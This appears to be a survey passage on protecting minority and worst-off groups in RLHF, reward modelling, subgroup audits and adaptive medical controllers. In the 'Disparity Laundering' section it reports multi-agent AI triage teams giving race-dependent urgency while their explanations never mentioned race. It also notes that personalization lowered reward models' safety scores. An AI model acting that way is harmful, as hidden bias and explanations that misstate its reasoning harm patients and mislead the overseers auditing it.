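Chakraborty and colleagues' remedy, MaxMin-RLHF, applies the worst-group objective to preferences. It does not need group labels, but developers must know which person made each comparison and decide how many groups to look for. The procedure has five steps:

1. Start with one reward model per group.
2. Assign each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices.
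3. Refit each reward model to the people assigned to it, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups settle.
4. Have the chatbot answer a batch of prompts and calculate each group's average reward.
5. Train the chatbot to raise the reward of whichever group has the lowest, then return to step 4.

In symbols, the last two steps

maximize over π the minimum over u of E[ r_u(x, y) ] − drift penalty

where r_u(x, y) is group u's reward for answer y to prompt x, and the penalty keeps the chatbot π close to the original model.

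In a small test, 80% of the simulated users wanted positive movie reviews and 20% wanted short ones. A chatbot trained on a single reward model wrote positive reviews that were too long for the minority. The two preferences did not conflict, and MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short.

Chakraborty and colleagues also trained a larger model for three pairs of groups. Judging by each group's preferences, GPT-4 chose MaxMin-RLHF's answers over the original model's 54.5% to 60.0% of the time in all six groups. With a single reward model and a ratio of 10:1, it chose the trained model's answers only 45% to 46% of the time for the smaller groups, so training had made the chatbot worse for them.

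However, MaxMin-RLHF apparently learned from groups of equal size in this test. It beat a single reward model that also learned from equal groups by only 8.0, 2.0 and 2.9 points for the three groups that were minorities in the other tests. The test used just 50 prompts, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

MaxMin-RLHF also has to compare rewards between groups, but people's choices alone don't provide enough information to do that. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 10 to all of one group's scores would fit its choices equally well, but could move that group from worst-off to best-off. Developers therefore have to choose a zero point for each group, such as the average score of the original model's answers. As with the baseline for harm, who counts as badly served can depend on this choice.

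### Why small groups need shared features

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the movie-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. MaxMin-RLHF served the minority about as well as the majority only when the minority made up about 20% or more of the population.

The problem is that each reward model learns only from its own group's comparisons. The bound on its error shrinks roughly in proportion to

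1 / √N_u

where N_u is the number of comparisons from group u. If a group makes up 1% of 10,000 comparisons, it contributes 100, and its bound is ten times what it would be if all 10,000 could help. MaxMin-RLHF may give this group all the weight, but it then trains the chatbot toward a poor estimate of what the group wants.

SharedRep-RLHF uses what the groups have in common. It writes each group's reward as

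r_u(x, y) = φ(x, y) · B w_u

where φ(x, y) is a list of numbers describing the prompt and answer. B combines these numbers into K shared features, which might correspond to traits such as brevity or correctness, and w_u contains the weight that group u gives to each feature. The method learns B from everyone's comparisons. If φ has 768 numbers and K is 2, a separate reward model has 768 values to estimate for each group, while SharedRep-RLHF has only two group weights, which must sum to one.

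Mukherjee and colleagues derive an error bound that shrinks for every group as the whole dataset grows. The bound is probably too optimistic for the smallest groups. If a group contributed no comparisons, the data would not determine its weights, however much other groups contributed.

Both methods were tested on movie reviews and math problems. The majority wanted short reviews, and the minority wanted positive, fairly short ones. For math, both groups valued correct answers, but the majority mainly wanted brevity and the minority mainly wanted step-by-step explanations. The table shows the minority's average score, where higher is better.

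| Minority share | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: SharedRep | Math: MaxMin | Math: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Sharing features helped most when the minority was small. In the math test, feature sharing did worse than MaxMin-RLHF at minority shares of 15% and 20%, possibly because the shared features restrict a group that has enough data of its own. Random variation in training may also have contributed, since MaxMin-RLHF scored lower at 5% than at 1%. Neither method matched a chatbot trained on the true rewards, which scored 0.808 for reviews and 0.415 for math.

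The groups in both tests had something in common. If a minority has a need that nobody else shares, the method still has to learn about it from that minority's few comparisons.

### Weighting groups without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chatbot without a reward model, making preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, relative to the original model. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) combines DPO with the gradual weights of Group DRO. This method avoids the zero-point problem because its loss depends only on differences between answers. But like Group DRO, it may give extra weight to a group just because the group's choices are hard to predict, for example when its members choose inconsistently.

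Ramesh and colleagues tested a variant of the method on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using a model with 2 billion parameters. The variant improved accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the differences in loss between countries. But the prompts named the country, so the model could give each country a different answer instead of finding a compromise. Training also treated the most common answer in each country as correct, so if 55% of a country's respondents chose one answer, the views of the other 45% did not count.

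The method offers no significant advantage when groups are similar in size and difficulty, according to Ramesh and colleagues, and it can lower average performance. Its abbreviation, GRPO, is also the usual one for Group Relative Policy Optimization, an unrelated method that scores each answer relative to a batch of others. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) adapts that method to compare each answer's reward with those of its own preference group. An answer that scores 3 in a group where 2 is typical then counts as good, even if answers in another group typically score 8.

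### Reward models that take the user into account

A user-conditioned reward model scores an answer y to a prompt x for a particular user u, so r(x, y) becomes r(x, y, u). One version learns a short list of numbers for each user and is trained to predict both that user's choices and people's choices in general. Another, variational preference learning, infers a similar list from a sample of the user's past comparisons, so it can also handle new users.

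Dong and colleagues compared eight personalization methods on three datasets. When users strongly disagreed, accuracy differed by up to 36% between methods. Training a separate reward model for each user was a strong baseline, and a version trained on two objectives beat it by up to 6%. Both protected users with minority preferences but adapted poorly to new users, while variational preference learning had the opposite strengths and weaknesses.

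Reward models still often misjudge which answer suits a particular user. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 questions from different users, each with two good answers, only one of which meets that user's personal criteria. Without any information about the user, the best reward model picked the right answer 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the topic. Ma and colleagues attribute part of this success to personal criteria overlapping with general preferences. Human raters also found the rejected answers slightly less helpful in general, so a model could sometimes choose correctly without knowing what the user wanted.

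Five reward models fine-tuned for personalization scored between 49% and 68%. The test put them at a disadvantage because they were trained on different data and some normally use several questions per user. Giving standard reward models a user's past questions made them less accurate. Inferring a list of the user's likely criteria from those questions and giving the reward model that list worked better.

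Human ratings of personalized answers are also hard to predict. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), trained reward models reached a correlation of only about 0.3 with those ratings. Even trained human raters agreed only moderately with one another, which suggests that the user should be the judge. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) addresses a harder version of the problem, in which the data don't show who made each choice.

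Users can be dissatisfied even when they share the majority's preferences. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Pang and Kawahara, 2025) studied emotional-support conversations and defined the minority as users who gave high ratings no more than 60% of the time. These users rated 44% of emotion-oriented replies highly, compared with 33% of replies that offered questions, information or suggestions. For the majority, the figures were 94% and 91%. Both groups preferred emotion-oriented replies, so the minority may have needed better support more than a different style.

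### One compromise, protection for the worst-off, or several models?

Suppose 80 users want short answers and 20 want detailed ones.

| Answer given | 80 users | 20 users | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short for everyone | +5 | −5 | 3.0 |
| Detailed for everyone | −5 | +5 | −3.0 |
| Medium for everyone | +2 | +1 | 1.8 |
| Each group's favorite | +5 | +5 | 5.0 |

A pooled reward model and the average objective both select the short answer. The worst-group objective selects the medium answer if everyone has to get the same one. It would do so even if everyone disliked the medium answer and scored it −1, because −1 is better than −5.

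A single compromise makes most sense when a chatbot cannot tell users apart or has to give everyone the same answer. Even then, developers can represent differing preferences separately until the final decision. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes learning a reward model for each annotator from shared features, then having a jury of these models decide. The result depends on which models are on the jury and how their votes are combined, but developers make those choices explicitly, whereas RLHF applies Borda count without anyone having chosen it.

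Protecting the worst-off group is most attractive when one answer can satisfy everyone, as with the short, positive reviews. When no such answer exists, someone has to give something up, and a later section discusses how much. The method also depends on a good estimate of what each group wants, which is hardest to get for the small groups that most need protection.

Giving each group its own model, or serving all groups with one model that adapts to each, has the highest mean in the table and harms nobody. Competition between companies might produce a similar result. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) proves that, under certain market conditions, every user can get the benefits of a fully aligned model even if no company shares any user's goals. Without personalization, the guarantee requires stronger conditions. The result is theoretical, and the tests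 of reward models suggest that chatbots often cannot yet tell what a particular user wants. The case for adapting to differences in style is still strong when a wrong guess would do little harm, but a developer would need much better evidence that the chatbot recognizes each group when the stakes are higher.

### When a group's preference harms its members

All these methods treat people's choices as evidence of what is good for them. A low-income student who has never heard of the Pell Grant may prefer an answer about campus life to one that explains the grant. A reward model fitted only to low-income students' choices could learn to leave out the information they need, even if it predicted those choices perfectly.

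The two gamblers from the earlier example present a worse problem, because a method that learns their preferences more accurately also gets better at giving them harmful answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Personalization can also weaken safety even when nobody asks for unsafe answers. Dong and colleagues found that personalizing reward models lowered their scores on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20%, even though much of the data concerned writing style or summaries of Reddit posts.

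A strong need and a harmful craving can look the same in comparison data, because in both cases a few people consistently choose an answer that most others reject. To tell them apart, developers need to know what happened afterwards, such as whether the student received financial aid or the gambler lost more money.

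## How can a harmed subgroup be found?

Even when developers know how everyone fared, those running a subgroup audit still have to work out which group did badly. The harmed group may have no name and may contain too few people to measure the harm.

### How many people an audit needs

If a type makes up 2% of the population, a random sample of 50 people has a 36% chance (0.98 to the power of 50) of including none of them. A sample needs 149 people to bring that chance below 5%. It would then typically include three members of the type, which is enough to notice that the type exists but not to measure harm.

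Suppose members of this type lose 5 points on average under a controller, and individual results have a standard deviation of 20 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the loss at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs about 126 members of the type, which means testing about 6,300 people. This assumes that the auditor can compare each person's result with what standard care would have given them, as a simulator allows. In a randomized trial, where each person gets only one of the two treatments, the auditor needs about 250 members in each arm, or about 25,000 people in total. The auditor can avoid most of this testing by recruiting members of the type directly, but only if the auditor can recognize them.

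Rare, serious harms are even harder to rule out. If none of 20 people in a subgroup has a dangerous reaction, the true rate for that subgroup could still be as high as 14%.

The choice of groups matters for audits as it does for training. In the earlier grouping by sex, all ten sensitive and rare patients are women. If an audit used those groups, controller A's average would be +10 for men and +5.60 for women. Both are better than standard care, so the audit would find no harmed group even though A harms ten women.

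### Combinations of traits

Audits of single traits can miss a harmed subgroup. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which half of a population is Black and half is white, with equal numbers of men and women in each half. A classifier approves every Black man and every white woman, and rejects every Black woman and every white man. Separate audits by race and by sex find no difference, because the classifier approves 50% of men, women, Black people and white people.

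Milder versions of this problem occur in practice. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes tests in which common fairness methods often equalized results between groups defined by a single trait but left substantial differences between groups defined by a combination of traits.

Checking every combination of traits can leave few patients in each group and cause many false alarms. Ten yes-or-no traits produce 1,024 combinations, so even 100,000 patients would leave an average of only 98 in each. If a controller does exactly as well as standard care for everyone, tests at the 5% level would still flag about 51 of the 1,024 groups, and about 26 of those would appear to be harmed.

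A stricter threshold can keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but detecting the 5-point loss would then take about 385 members of a group instead of 126. Another option is to search one half of the data and test the groups that appear harmed on the other half. Usually at most one of the 26 false alarms would show up again in the second test. However, each half contains fewer members of any harmed group, which makes real harm harder to detect.

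### Auditing as a learning problem

With enough traits, there are too many combinations to check one by one, so Kearns and colleagues treat the search as a prediction task. The auditor trains a second model to predict the classifier's decisions from people's traits. If the classifier treats some group unusually, membership in that group helps predict its decisions, and any rule that predicts the decisions better than chance describes a group that the classifier treats differently. The auditor can also train the second model to predict the classifier's errors.

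Kearns and colleagues prove that searching for a harmed subgroup is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that does somewhat better than chance even when no available rule fits the data well. This problem is computationally hard in the worst case, even for groups defined by simple combinations of traits. An auditor therefore cannot expect a fast method that always finds the harmed group, and an unsuccessful search does not prove that no group is harmed. Ordinary learning methods can still work well on real data. In a dataset on crime in US communities, they used regression to search groups defined by weighted sums of 18 traits.

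The auditor has to limit which groups count, because every imperfect classifier fails the group of people it misclassified, and an auditor who can draw any boundary will always find that group.

Small groups also count for less in this kind of audit. Kearns and colleagues multiply the gap in a group's results by the group's share of the population, and require the product to stay below a limit. With a limit of 0.01, a group that makes up half the population can differ from the average by up to 2 percentage points, but a group that makes up 2% can differ by up to 50. This weighting stops tiny groups with noisy results from dominating the audit, but it gives rare types little protection, much as the average objective does.

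### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues combine the search with a correction in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). They consider models that predict the probability of an event, such as a bad reaction to a drug. A model is calibrated for a group S if its predictions match the true probabilities on average at every level of prediction v:

| v − average true probability among members of S with prediction v | ≤ α

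where α is the tolerance. The definition exempts up to a fraction α of each group. A model is multicalibrated if it is calibrated for every group in a chosen collection, including groups that overlap.

The correction works as a loop:

1. Start with any set of predictions, such as 50% for everyone.
2. For each group and each level of prediction, compare the prediction with the observed rate.
3. If they differ by more than the tolerance, shift those people's predictions by the difference.
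4. Repeat until no group needs a correction.

Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for each of 1,000 patients, and 100 of them have a reaction, so the model is calibrated overall. But 20 of the patients share a trait, and 8 of those 20 react, so the loop raises their predictions to 40%. The other 980 patients keep their prediction of 10%, and 9.4% of them react. If the tolerance is one percentage point, that gap is small enough for the loop to stop.

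Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the loop always ends and that the number of examples it needs is at most on the order of

log(number of groups) / ( α^5.5 · γ^1.5 )

where γ is the smallest group's share of the population. Going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles this bound. Lowering the smallest share from 10% to 2% raises it about elevenfold, and halving the tolerance raises it about 45-fold. Computing time is a separate obstacle, because finding the next group to correct is as hard as Kearns and colleagues' search.

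Multicalibration barely reduces accuracy. The corrected model's mean squared error exceeds the original's by less than 6α, and any large change to the predictions makes them more accurate. In the choice between controllers A and C, by contrast, protecting the rare patients leaves typical patients much worse off. The difference arises because a single treatment rule may have to favor one patient over another, while predictions can be accurate for both.

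However, accurate predictions do not improve the treatment. The doctor now knows that 20 patients face a 40% risk, but still has to find something safer for them. The guarantee also covers only groups the recorded data can define. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may mean little if the records lack the relevant traits or contain too few examples.

### Groups that no record names

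A category in medical data often combines cases that differ in important ways. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues call this hidden stratification. Their paper, *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), tests three ways to uncover it.

One method is for an expert to label finer categories in the test data. For example, a model that detected 98.1% of 643 hip fractures found only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. This method depends on the expert thinking of the right categories in advance.

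Another way is to look through the model's mistakes for a pattern. A radiologist who did this for a chest X-ray model noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed were in patients without a chest drain. A drain is the usual treatment for a collapsed lung, and 80% of the cases in the test data had one. The model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a patient with the condition above one without it, was 0.87 overall. It was 0.94 for cases with a drain but only 0.77 for cases without one, which were the untreated patients whose lives may depend on the diagnosis.

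The third way is to let an algorithm group the cases. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered cases by the image features the model had computed internally, then compared the clusters' error rates. For collapsed lungs, 84% of the cases in the low-error cluster had a drain, compared with 17% in the high-error cluster, so the method separated the two kinds of patient without any labels for drains. It failed on X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands. Metal hardware appeared in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other, even though the model performed very differently on cases with hardware and cases of degenerative joint disease.

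Sohoni and colleagues' 2020 method, GEORGE, builds on this idea. It clusters a trained model's features within each class, then uses the clusters as groups for Group DRO. Its benefit depends on whether the clusters match the cause of the errors, as the earlier retraining experiments showed.

A more basic weakness of clustering is that the model's features may contain little trace of the detail that causes its errors. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training pushes networks to discard details irrelevant to the task, such as how a scanner was set up. Hospital records may not help either, because *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically important failures do not always correspond to the information developers have.

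### When better models do worse for some patients

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the model with the best average at one hospital is also the best choice at another, as developers often assume. They trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from four sources and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. Accuracy on the original sources had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy across all the new images, so models that did better on the original sources generally did better on the new one.

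They then used an algorithm, OODSelect, to look for a subset of the new images where the pattern reversed. It found one containing 55,000 images, or 77% of the total, with a correlation of −0.60, so models that were more accurate at the original hospitals tended to be less accurate on these images. The remaining 23% was enough to hide this reversal in the average.

One of the researchers went further in MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, saying that the best model on average could be the worst one for 6% to 75% of the new data. A negative correlation across many models doesn't establish that, because it describes a tendency and doesn't show that the top model came last. The algorithm also chose the images to make the correlation as low as possible.

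Still, the way the images were selected probably did not create the reversal. Salaudeen and colleagues confirmed it on models that the algorithm had not used to choose the images. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and the images that models misclassified most often showed almost no correlation, so the reversed subset is not just the hardest images. Its size varied widely between datasets, and it made up only 6% of one set of drawings and photos.

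Finding such a subset does not explain who is in it. Models that were better on average did worse for patients with pleural conditions (which affect the lining of the lungs), but one label for such conditions applied to 68% of the subset and 61% of all the new images. That difference is too small for a hospital to use the label to decide which patients need a different model.

### Auditing a controller from old records

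A controller's actions affect what happens next, so an auditor cannot simply mark each action right or wrong. Trying the controller on patients to see whom it harms would defeat the purpose of the audit. Off-policy evaluation instead estimates how a new controller π would have done from records of an old one, π₀. A common version is a weighted average of the recorded returns:

value of π = Σ w_i R_i / Σ w_i, where w_i = the product over steps t of π(a_t | h_t) / π₀(a_t | h_t)

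An episode recorded under the old controller gets a high weight if the new controller would probably have taken the same actions. The auditor can calculate the weighted average return for each group and subtract the group's average return under the old controller. If the old controller is standard care, a negative difference means that the new controller harms the group on average.

*Off-Policy Selection for Initiating Human-Centric Experimental Design* (2024) uses this difference to define the groups. It divides past participants, such as students in a course, into groups so that the best candidate policy for each group improves on the existing policy as much as possible. It then assigns each newcomer to a group based on their initial state.

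Long episodes leave little usable data. If the two controllers agree 80% of the time at each step, only 1.2% of 20-step episodes match in full. A group of 100 patients would provide about one usable episode. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* warns that a controller can therefore appear to help a subgroup when the records barely support any estimate. *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026) similarly cautions against ranking subgroups by their estimated benefit alone, because uncertain estimates lead to unstable decisions.

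In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025), Ozolcer and Bae evaluated a health-coaching chatbot in this way. The chatbot could answer directly or use tools, such as web search and data analysis. Always using tools gave a main score of 0.304, compared with 0.044 for never using them. The table shows how switching to always using tools changed the estimates for four types of user. Self-efficacy is a person's confidence in handling difficulties.

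| Type of user | Change in objective score | Change in satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| High health literacy, high self-efficacy | +0.575 | −0.107 |
| High health literacy, low self-efficacy | +0.595 | +0.525 |
| Low health literacy, low self-efficacy | +0.165 | −0.431 |
| Low health literacy, high self-efficacy | −0.315 | −1.436 |

The last group did worse on both measures, which the average had hidden. But the study had only seven users, so at least one of the four types had no more than one member, and the result for a type may describe a single person. The average gain is also doubtful, because always using tools scored slightly lower than never using them on both the objective score and satisfaction. It scored higher only in a total that weighted these parts differently depending on a user's health literacy. Ozolcer and Bae also evaluated each reply separately, so the estimates leave out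 effects that build up over a conversation.

### Searching a simulator for patients who do badly

In a simulator, the auditor can run any virtual patient under both the controller and standard care, and so search directly for the type that the controller harms most:

minimize over c the difference J(π; c) − J(π₀; c)

where c must stay within a plausible range. Testing random patients is a slow way to do this. A random 1,000 virtual patients would miss a type that makes up 0.1% of the population 37% of the time. A guided search uses the results so far to choose the next patient, moving toward traits where the controller's advantage shrinks. The methods described earlier that pick hard tasks for training could also pick hard patients for testing.

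A simulation study can be large and still cover few types of patient. *KnowSafe* (2023) ran 17,640 simulations of insulin controllers, equivalent to more than 25 years of treatment. For each virtual patient, it combined 14 fault settings, such as a biased sensor or a stopped pump, with seven starting glucose levels, three start times and three durations. The simulations cover faults thoroughly, but they use only 20 virtual patients, which is probably too few to include a rare type.

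A simulator may also be based on very few people. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2021) tested insulin controllers on Glucosym, a simulator whose patient models come from 10 real adults. A search can vary the parameters of those models, but it may produce combinations that no living person has. A doctor or physiologist therefore needs to check whether the simulated patients with the worst results are realistic. The auditor should also rerun the simulations of those patients with new random events, because the worst result of a large search is often partly due to bad luck.

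### Audits that pass while a difference remains

A model can be equally accurate for two groups and still treat them differently. *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) provides an example using teams of five AI agents that discussed emergency patients and agreed on a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The teams were given 120 real cases, each in several versions that differed only in the patient's stated race. The researchers tested five models, each with four communication patterns, such as letting every agent read all the others' answers or passing answers along a chain.

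In all 20 combinations, teams gave the Black version of a patient more urgent triage on average than the white version. The gaps ranged from 0.019 to 0.069 levels, where a gap of 0.05 equals moving one patient in 20 by one level. An accuracy audit would have missed this, because average error differed by at most 0.044 levels between the two versions. The agents' explanations did not reveal the gap either. In one follow-up, none of the 1,983 explanations for differing decisions mentioned race.

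Wang and colleagues found the gap by running the whole system on both versions of each patient and comparing the final decisions. A hospital that looked at one record at a time would miss the gap, because each decision would seem plausible. Comparing real Black and white patients would not be conclusive, because their conditions may differ.

The direction of the gap is well supported. The agents recommended more urgent care for the Black version in 57 of 60 runs, and the gap was zero in the other three. The claims about communication patterns are weaker. Discussion widened the gap in 12 of the 20 combinations, narrowed it in seven and left it unchanged in one. For one model, Mistral, the gap in the agents' first answers ranged from 0.022 to 0.086 across patterns, even though the agents had not yet communicated. Chance alone can therefore produce differences as large as those between the patterns.

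The study also measured unequal treatment, not harm as defined here. More urgent triage could help a patient who would otherwise have waited too long, but it could also lead to unnecessary tests and delay care for someone who needs it more.

Telling the system to be fair at the final step, or removing mentions of race there, changed the gap by at most about 0.02 levels, because the agents' earlier triage scores already contained the difference. Asking every agent to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. Removing race before any agent saw the case necessarily eliminated the gap and barely changed accuracy, but this would not work if other details in a record revealed the patient's race.

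Swapping a word in a record works only for traits that a word can express. Nobody can edit a real patient's insulin sensitivity, for example, to see what would have happened. The equivalent for chatbots is to vary what the user reveals. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, standard tests that did not do this did not detect the targeted manipulation.

### What regulators ask for

In its January 2025 draft guidance on medical devices that use AI, the FDA recommends that labeling report how well a device performs in important subgroups. It suggests breaking results down by patient characteristics such as sex, age, race, ethnicity and disease severity, and by location and equipment, with confidence intervals for all performance estimates. It also recommends that manufacturers state known limitations, such as training data that included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease. The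 recommendations are not binding, and Chen (2026), in *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance*, still described the document as a draft in May 2026.

Automated insulin pumps and closed-loop anesthesia also fall under FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023). This guidance is final but not binding either. It makes no specific recommendations about machine learning, but advises manufacturers to discuss their test plans for learned controllers with the agency. According to FDA Law Blog's *Keeping the Patient in the Loop*, the earlier draft called for tests under foreseeable worst-case conditions and across all combinations of a device's adjustable settings, though a manufacturer could test every setting and still leave out a type of patient.

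When its rules for high-risk systems begin to apply, the European Union's AI Act will require developers to document each system's accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom it is meant to be used.

These requirements would help show when a device works poorly for older patients or at certain hospitals. They are less likely to reveal harm to people whose shared trait nobody has recorded.

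### After the audit

An audit can identify a group of harmed patients, but it does not help them by itself. Developers' options depend on why the group does badly and whether they can recognize its members before treatment.

Suppose an audit of controller A finds the two rare patients, and a blood test can identify others like them. The clinic can keep those patients on standard care and use A for everyone else. The mean rises from 7.80 to 8.60, and the number of patients harmed falls from ten to eight. If the clinic can also identify the sensitive patients and keep them on standard care, the mean rises to 9.00 and nobody is harmed. This mean is higher than that of any of the three controllers, although the patients kept on standard care get no benefit.

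Without such a test, the clinic knows that A harms about 10% of its patients but not which ones. It can choose B or C for everyone, or look for signs of a patient's type in how they respond to treatment.

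## When can adapting to each person remove the conflict?

Each controller in the hundred-patient example applies one rule to everyone, so developers have to choose between improving the average and protecting the tail. A controller that could identify each patient's type could use A for typical patients, B for sensitive ones and C for rare ones. As an earlier section showed, this would give a mean of 9.34 and harm nobody.

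The objectives in earlier sections would no longer conflict either. This controller's CVaR over the worst 10% is 3.4, compared with 1.2 for B, and its worst group scores +1, the same as C's. Much of the trade-off between average and tail therefore comes from a lack of information. A conflict remains where people must receive the same action, or where the controller must act before it has identified whom it is treating.

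### Inferring a type from responses

Without a test that reveals the type in advance, a controller can start from each type's share of the population and update these probabilities as it sees how the patient responds. Bayes' rule gives the update:

P(c | history) ∝ p_c × Π_t P(o_t | c, a_t, earlier history)

Here p_c is the share of type c, a_t is an action and o_t is what the controller observes after it. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a decision process that includes these updates, so the controller can choose an action partly for the information it will provide. A controller with a memory can also learn to adapt without calculating the probabilities explicitly, as the prostate cancer controller did.

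Suppose 98% of a clinic's patients are typical and 2% are rare. Under any of the three controllers, a warning sign appears in 10% of weeks for typical patients and 60% of weeks for rare ones. The table shows each controller's expected score for a patient who has had the sign every week so far.

| Weeks with the sign | Probability that the patient is rare | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.0 |
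| 1 | 11% | 4.5 | 5.1 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 42% | −11.2 | −0.2 | 2.2 |

A controller that maximizes the expected score would switch from A to B after the first sign and to C after the second, when the patient is still more likely to be typical than rare. If the two types were equally common, a single sign would raise the probability of the rare type to 86%. Rare types take longer to recognize because their probability starts low, and until they are recognized, these patients receive treatment chosen mainly for typical patients.

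### A cautious start

Suppose the score builds up evenly over the treatment, and the controller learns each patient's type a fifth of the way through. From then on, it uses the best of A, B and C for that patient. The result depends on how it treats everyone before then.

| First fifth of treatment | Typical | Sensitive | Rare | Mean | Patients harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10.0 | +2.2 | −7.2 | 9.03 | 2 |
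| B | +9.4 | +4.0 | −1.2 | 8.76 | 2 |
| C | +8.6 | +3.4 | +1.0 | 8.03 | 0 |

The average objective selects starting with A, which still harms the two rare patients even though the controller soon recognizes them. Starting with C harms nobody and has a higher mean than using A throughout, as long as learning takes no more than about 23% of the treatment.

A gentle start may also reveal less. Sensitive and rare patients both score +1 under C, so a controller that sees only scores cannot tell them apart. Once it has identified the ten patients who are not typical, it can give them all B for the remaining four fifths of the treatment, for a mean of 7.86, or keep them on C, for a mean of 7.84. A controller that maximizes the average would choose B and harm the rare patients. A short trial of B would separate the groups, because B helps sensitive patients and harms rare ones. But if the trial takes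 up more than one eleventh of the treatment, it leaves the rare patients worse off than standard care would.

These sums assume that later gains can make up for early losses, but nothing can make up for a fatal overdose. A filter on unsafe actions, like the one Kwon and colleagues built for insulin, can limit the danger while the controller learns, but its predictions may also be inaccurate for an unusual patient.

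Some early loss is hard to avoid. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that exploration brings poor rewards at first but provides the knowledge that makes later rewards possible. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026) compares two ways of exploring. Forced experiments can identify everything about how a patient responds, but the patient's total loss, compared with the best policy for them, keeps growing in proportion to time. If experiments continue only while a better policy might still exist, the total loss grows more slowly than time, so the average loss per week shrinks toward zero. This guarantee limits only the total, so the loss in the first week could still be large.

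### Learning one person's insulin needs

*Data-Driven Personalization of Automated Insulin Delivery* shows how slow careful learning can be. Its algorithm starts from an insulin controller tuned for the population and adjusts two settings once a day. One scales the background insulin, and the other sets how cautious the controller is about overlapping doses. To find out which direction helps, the algorithm keeps making small deliberate changes and compares each day's glucose risk. Part of the bound on its error is

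1.58 · ν / c + 0.79 · L · c

where c is the size of the deliberate changes, ν is the random variation from day to day, and L is how sharply the risk curve bends. If the changes are too small, the noise hides their effect. If they are too large, they give a distorted picture of the curve near the current settings.

This part of the bound is smallest when c = √(2ν / L). A person whose days vary four times as much needs deliberate changes twice as large, and even then the bound is twice as high. Someone with an irregular routine may therefore have to make larger changes and still get less reliable results.

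In 100 simulated adults, time in range rose by 2% after 4 weeks, 3% after 8 and 4% after 17. Fox and colleagues' controllers needed more than two years of data to adapt to a new patient, but they had to learn far more than two settings.

A language model can adapt within days by taking notes. In *DiabAgent*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 control a simulated insulin pump and record how each patient responded to meals, activity and insulin. They ran six cases for a week each and scored glucose control from 0 to 100.

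| | Day 1 | Day 4 | Day 7 | Whole week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes erased every day | 72.6 | 76.3 | 73.9 | 71.1 |
| Notes kept | 73.1 | 76.6 | 80.5 | 74.4 |
| Notes kept, with a daily review and plan | 72.7 | 83.8 | 85.6 | 78.7 |

No version lost points for low glucose, so learning did not cause that harm here. But each version ran only once per case, and six cases are too few to show how the method would do with rare patients.

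Another of their simulations shows how inference can go wrong. An adolescent's infusion set was leaking, so she received only a fraction of the insulin the model ordered. The model repeatedly attributed the effects to unreported food or a change in her insulin needs. It replaced the set after 13 hours, which fixed the problem, but the leak came back twice and the model did not replace the set again. Over three days it requested 60 extra doses and scored 47.4, compared with 66.2 for OpenAPS, an open-source dosing algorithm. If the leak had stopped on its own, the added insulin could have become dangerous. An adaptive controller has to distinguish a person's lasting traits from temporary problems that look the same in the data.

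### Sepsis treatment for clusters of similar patients

A controller might need less data from a new patient if it could match them to similar earlier ones. In *MedGym*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) tested how much a good match would help in sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They built 770 simulated patients, each fitted to one real intensive-care record, and grouped them into 70 clusters by how their condition changed under the same treatment. Each cluster had ten patients for training and one for testing.

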